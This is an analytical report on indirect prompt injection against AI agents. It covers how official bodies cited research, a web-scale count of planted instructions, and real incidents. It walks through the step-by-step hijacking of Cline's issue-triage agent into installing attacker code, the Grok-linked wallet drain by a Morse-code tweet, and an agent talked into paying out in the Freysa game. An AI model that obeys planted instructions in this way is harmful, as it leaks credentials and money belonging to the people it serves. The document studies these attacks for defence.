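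### Why officials might cite a paper instead of a demonstration

The documents differ a good deal in what they cite on prompt injection.

| Document | Informal posts cited | Papers cited | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list, October 2023 | Seven | Four | A voluntary list of risks and precautions |
| BSI warning, July 2023 | None by the demonstrators | One | A warning with recommendations |
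| NCSC post, August 2023 | A Reddit thread and a company blog | None | Advice |
| US hijacking tests, January 2025 | None | Two | Test results and shared code |
| NCSC post, December 2025 | Several, including Willison's | At least one | Advice matched to a voluntary standard |

Officials have good reason to prefer a paper because it defines the attack in general terms, is less likely than a tweet to change or disappear, and gives the agency a source to cite if a vendor disputes the warning. A post about a live product may include attack text that readers can copy, and an agency that links to it could help attackers or seem to single out one company.

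BSI is the clearest case for this explanation, because it said that demonstrations had prompted its warning but left nearly all of them out of the bibliography. It cited a company's blog post and an unfinished OWASP draft, so a general rule against informal sources would not explain the omission. BSI may have wanted to avoid linking directly to working attacks. But the bibliography is so short that BSI may have chosen one general source and seen no need to document each example.

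The NCSC's 2023 post, a conversational blog post that linked to Reddit, is evidence against a general preference for citing papers. The type of document may therefore affect what gets cited more than the type of institution does. NIST's formal taxonomy and CAISI's dataset follow academic citation habits, while some contributors to the OWASP list had published the posts it cites.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the agencies. An early draft of BSI's warning that linked to Rehberger's posts, and an editor's reason for removing the links, would show that the agency had deliberately replaced a demonstration with a paper. Emails released under freedom of information laws, or interviews with the people who wrote the documents, could show what officials were reading when they decided to act. They might also show that an official first learned of the attacks from a colleague, a vendor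 or the OWASP draft, and never saw the original post.

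## Whether real attacks followed the demonstrations

BSI's July 2023 warning and the demonstrations behind it were forecasts as well as reports. Greshake's team had pointed to data theft, self-spreading emails and manipulated coding tools. Demonstrations don't show when attacks will happen or how many victims there will be, so these forecasts are hard to score exactly.

By late 2026, an attacker had hijacked an AI agent working on a popular coding tool and used it to steal credentials. This matches two of the three predictions fairly well. The third, self-spreading messages, has much less support, because researchers built all three of the AI worms that Brodt and colleagues list.

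### Demonstrations, contests and attacks

Lists of incidents often mix very different kinds of events. Nearly all of the 36 entries that Brodt and colleagues analysed are demonstrations or studies by researchers and security companies, who attacked their own accounts or test systems. These show what an attacker could do but had no victims.

One exception is Freysa, a game in which the organisers put an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet and invited people to talk it into paying out. In November 2024 somebody succeeded, with tricks such as posing as an administrator, and received about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such an attack, though it was not a theft, because the organisers had offered the money as a prize. The game is still good evidence that a determined person can persuade a model to release money it was told to protect.

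Headlines also make it harder to tell demonstrations from real attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) described "four July attacks" on agents, all carried out by research teams. A reader who counted these as crimes would greatly overcount real attacks.

Attacks on unwilling victims began as early as 2022, with those on the remoteli.io bot, but did little harm at first. The first documented attack that stole something valuable came much later.

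### What people plant on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often people plant instructions for AI on public web pages. Its sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They searched the sample for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches were tutorials or news stories about the attack, so two reviewers checked the results, partly by grouping similar cases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two indexes of internet-connected computers, raised the total to 15,387. The extra cases help describe the injections but can't show how common they are.

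Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments and similar contributions. Most therefore did not come from intruders tampering with other people's pages.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
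| Disrupt the model | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse a profile or train on the text |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in a reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task for another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product or review it favourably |
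| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

The rows add up to more than the total because some injections had several purposes. Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted only the model's hidden instructions. Promotion was over a hundred times as common as attempted data theft, as readers of Willison's 2023 warning about shops might have expected.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and tested whether they worked by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model four versions of every page, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8.0% of their plain-text trials, and closed-source models in 0.6% of their trials across all four versions. Plain text was the riskiest format,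 probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers.

Some of the low rates are misleading. About a quarter of the trials with the server's full response ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long, so the model produced no summary and had no chance to follow the injection. In six other trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, not whether an agent would send an email or make a payment.

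The counts are a minimum because the search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and it did not cover private email. The search phrases came from academic papers, blog posts and published demonstrations, so the search was best at finding attacks that resembled known ones. This probably helps explain why 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright.

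Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, marketing, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Few of them used the data theft methods researchers published in 2025, and Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could represent very few pages.

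Security companies have found more worrying examples by looking for them. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, reported injections on live sites. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, one page contained 24 attempts, and another case was the first the company had seen of someone trying to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. In July, Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the security firm Zscaler had found hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These reports show that people are trying such attacks, but a planted instruction does harm only if an agent follows it.

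### The attack on Cline

The best-documented attack with real victims began with a researcher's test. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up Claude to read new problem reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude had permission to run commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could use this setup to publish a tampered version of Cline.

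1. The attacker files a report whose title contains an instruction to install a software package.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code floods the project's store of reusable files until GitHub discards the genuine ones, then puts altered files in their place.
4. That night, the program that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files, which send its publishing credentials to the attacker.
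5. The attacker uses the credentials to release an update.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw, reported it on 1 January 2026, and wrote three more times without a useful reply. He made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable system within about half an hour. Eight days later, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

The attack on Cline came before Khan published his post describing the method. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted report showing that someone had attacked Cline on 28 January. Khan had been testing the flaw on a public copy of the project, and the attacker's text used the same invented package name as his tests. This is strong evidence that the attacker copied Khan's informal demonstration before Khan meant to publish it. Khan also suspects that the attacker used a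 tool Khan had released earlier for tampering with stored files.

Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had cancelled all the exposed credentials, but it had deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes the command-line tool. The attacker's version was available there for eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a blog post summarised by LWN (2026), reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may be lower, because one computer can download a package several times.

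The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) records Cline's statement that it found no evidence of exposed user data. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, because OpenClaw is not malware and the same account had just probed a company repository that invited such testing. But even if the attacker meant no harm, Cline's users were victims who had not agreed to take part.

### A wallet, an invoice and a malicious script

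In May 2026 an attacker took tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankrbot, an automated trading service, had created the wallet, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that it creates one for every X account that interacts with it. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Bankrbot treated Grok's response as a payment order. This was another case of a confused deputy, because Bankrbot used Grok's authority on behalf of a stranger.

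The final loss is unclear. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026) says 80% of the money came back, while the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says all of it did.

Email attacks have also reached real companies. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000 that the security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, included a hidden instruction for any AI agent that read them. The instruction used the same kind of invisible characters as Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the trick was well known by 2026, so the senders could have learned it elsewhere. The invoices could also fool a person without any help from AI, so it would be hard to tell whether the injection had contributed to a loss.

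Other uses look less like the 2023 demonstrations, which mostly targeted ordinary users' assistants. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that a hacking group had put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that examine code (*Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*). The topic was probably meant to make a safety-trained model refuse to continue.

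Companies also plant instructions for AI agents. Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to prevent abuse of its services, so they could count as both a defence and an attempt to take data.

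### Was the risk inflated?

Demonstrators attacked popular products for more than three years while known victims remained scarce. Sceptics can argue that if a paragraph on a web page could steal someone's email, criminals should have adopted the method quickly. The researchers and security companies who publicised the attacks also had reputations to build or products to sell. Freestone (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that the security community spent two years calling the attack theoretical.

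The data support the sceptics' view that real attacks are rare. Both searches of the web found very little attempted data theft, and prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten based on its 2026 count of incidents. Freestone describes the findings of Google and the security firm Forcepoint as evidence that people now use the attack against working AI systems. But Google mostly found experiments and pranks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* says several of Forcepoint's examples seem fairly innocuous.

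One explanation is that agents had little access worth exploiting until recently. Google makes a version of this argument, saying that AI systems under an attacker's control often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. The attacks of 2026 fit this explanation well. Cline's agent could run commands and Bankrbot could move money, and someone attacked Cline only 38 days after its developers set up the agent. Limited access is not a complete explanation, because a ChatGPT plugin could already read a user's mailbox in May 2023. But GPT-4 often made mistakes in carrying out Positive Security's instructions that year, which supports Google's point about reliability.

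Thefts may also have happened without anyone noticing. The Cline case gives this some support, since the company believed its credentials were safe until the unauthorised version appeared. A thief who only wanted to read private data might never have been discovered. But unnoticed theft could explain any lack of evidence, so the idea needs a separate test. The web searches provide one, because they can find planted text whether or not a victim notices a theft. If thieves had often used ordinary public pages, Khodayari and colleagues would probably have found more than 13 attempts. Their search did not cover email or shared documents, so unnoticed theft remains plausible there.

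The least convincing explanation for the scarcity of real attacks is that vendors closed the easy routes. They closed many of the published ones, and better training probably helps explain why current models ignore most planted text. But ChatGPT's image leak stayed open for more than eight months after Samoilenko published it, apparently without a known theft, and later repairs can't explain why criminals showed so little interest before then. The repairs also haven't solved the underlying problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from.

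The best explanation is therefore that the demonstrators were right about what could happen but expected criminals to find it worthwhile too soon. Criminals may now be starting to see it as worthwhile. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for such attacks. However, Cline and the Grok wallet are still only two cases, and neither is known to have caused a large lasting loss.

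### Striking cases and common ones

While researchers were demonstrating attacks on assistants, criminals were using AI in simpler ways. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. All five from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, as did at least ten of the 27 from 2024. AI-assisted fraud therefore already had identifiable victims when most known prompt injections were tests. The list can't show which problem was more common, because it counts published reports and isn't designed to track hijacked agents.

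There is little evidence that the demonstrations drew effort away from such fraud. Stopping faked phone calls is largely the job of banks and employers, while fixing a chat window is the job of the company that makes it. Showing that effort was diverted would require evidence that someone moved staff or money from one problem to the other.

Prompt injection research was biased toward attacks that make an agent take a harmful action. Demonstrators preferred to show stolen emails and remote control of computers, and the benchmarks that followed mostly tested whether an agent took such an action. Blocking these actions does little against a page that gets a model to praise a product, since the model only has to write a biased summary. Researchers knew about this manipulation because Greshake's team had demonstrated it on Bing Chat in 2023. Prioritizing theft was still reasonable, because one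 stolen credential can do far more damage than many flattering reviews.

The Cline attack also depended on ordinary mistakes that a short demonstration of prompt injection would leave out. The company did not answer its security email, and the credentials for its test versions could also be used to publish the main product. Khan recommended separating those credentials and removing the agent's permission to run commands, neither of which requires a model that can recognise an attack.
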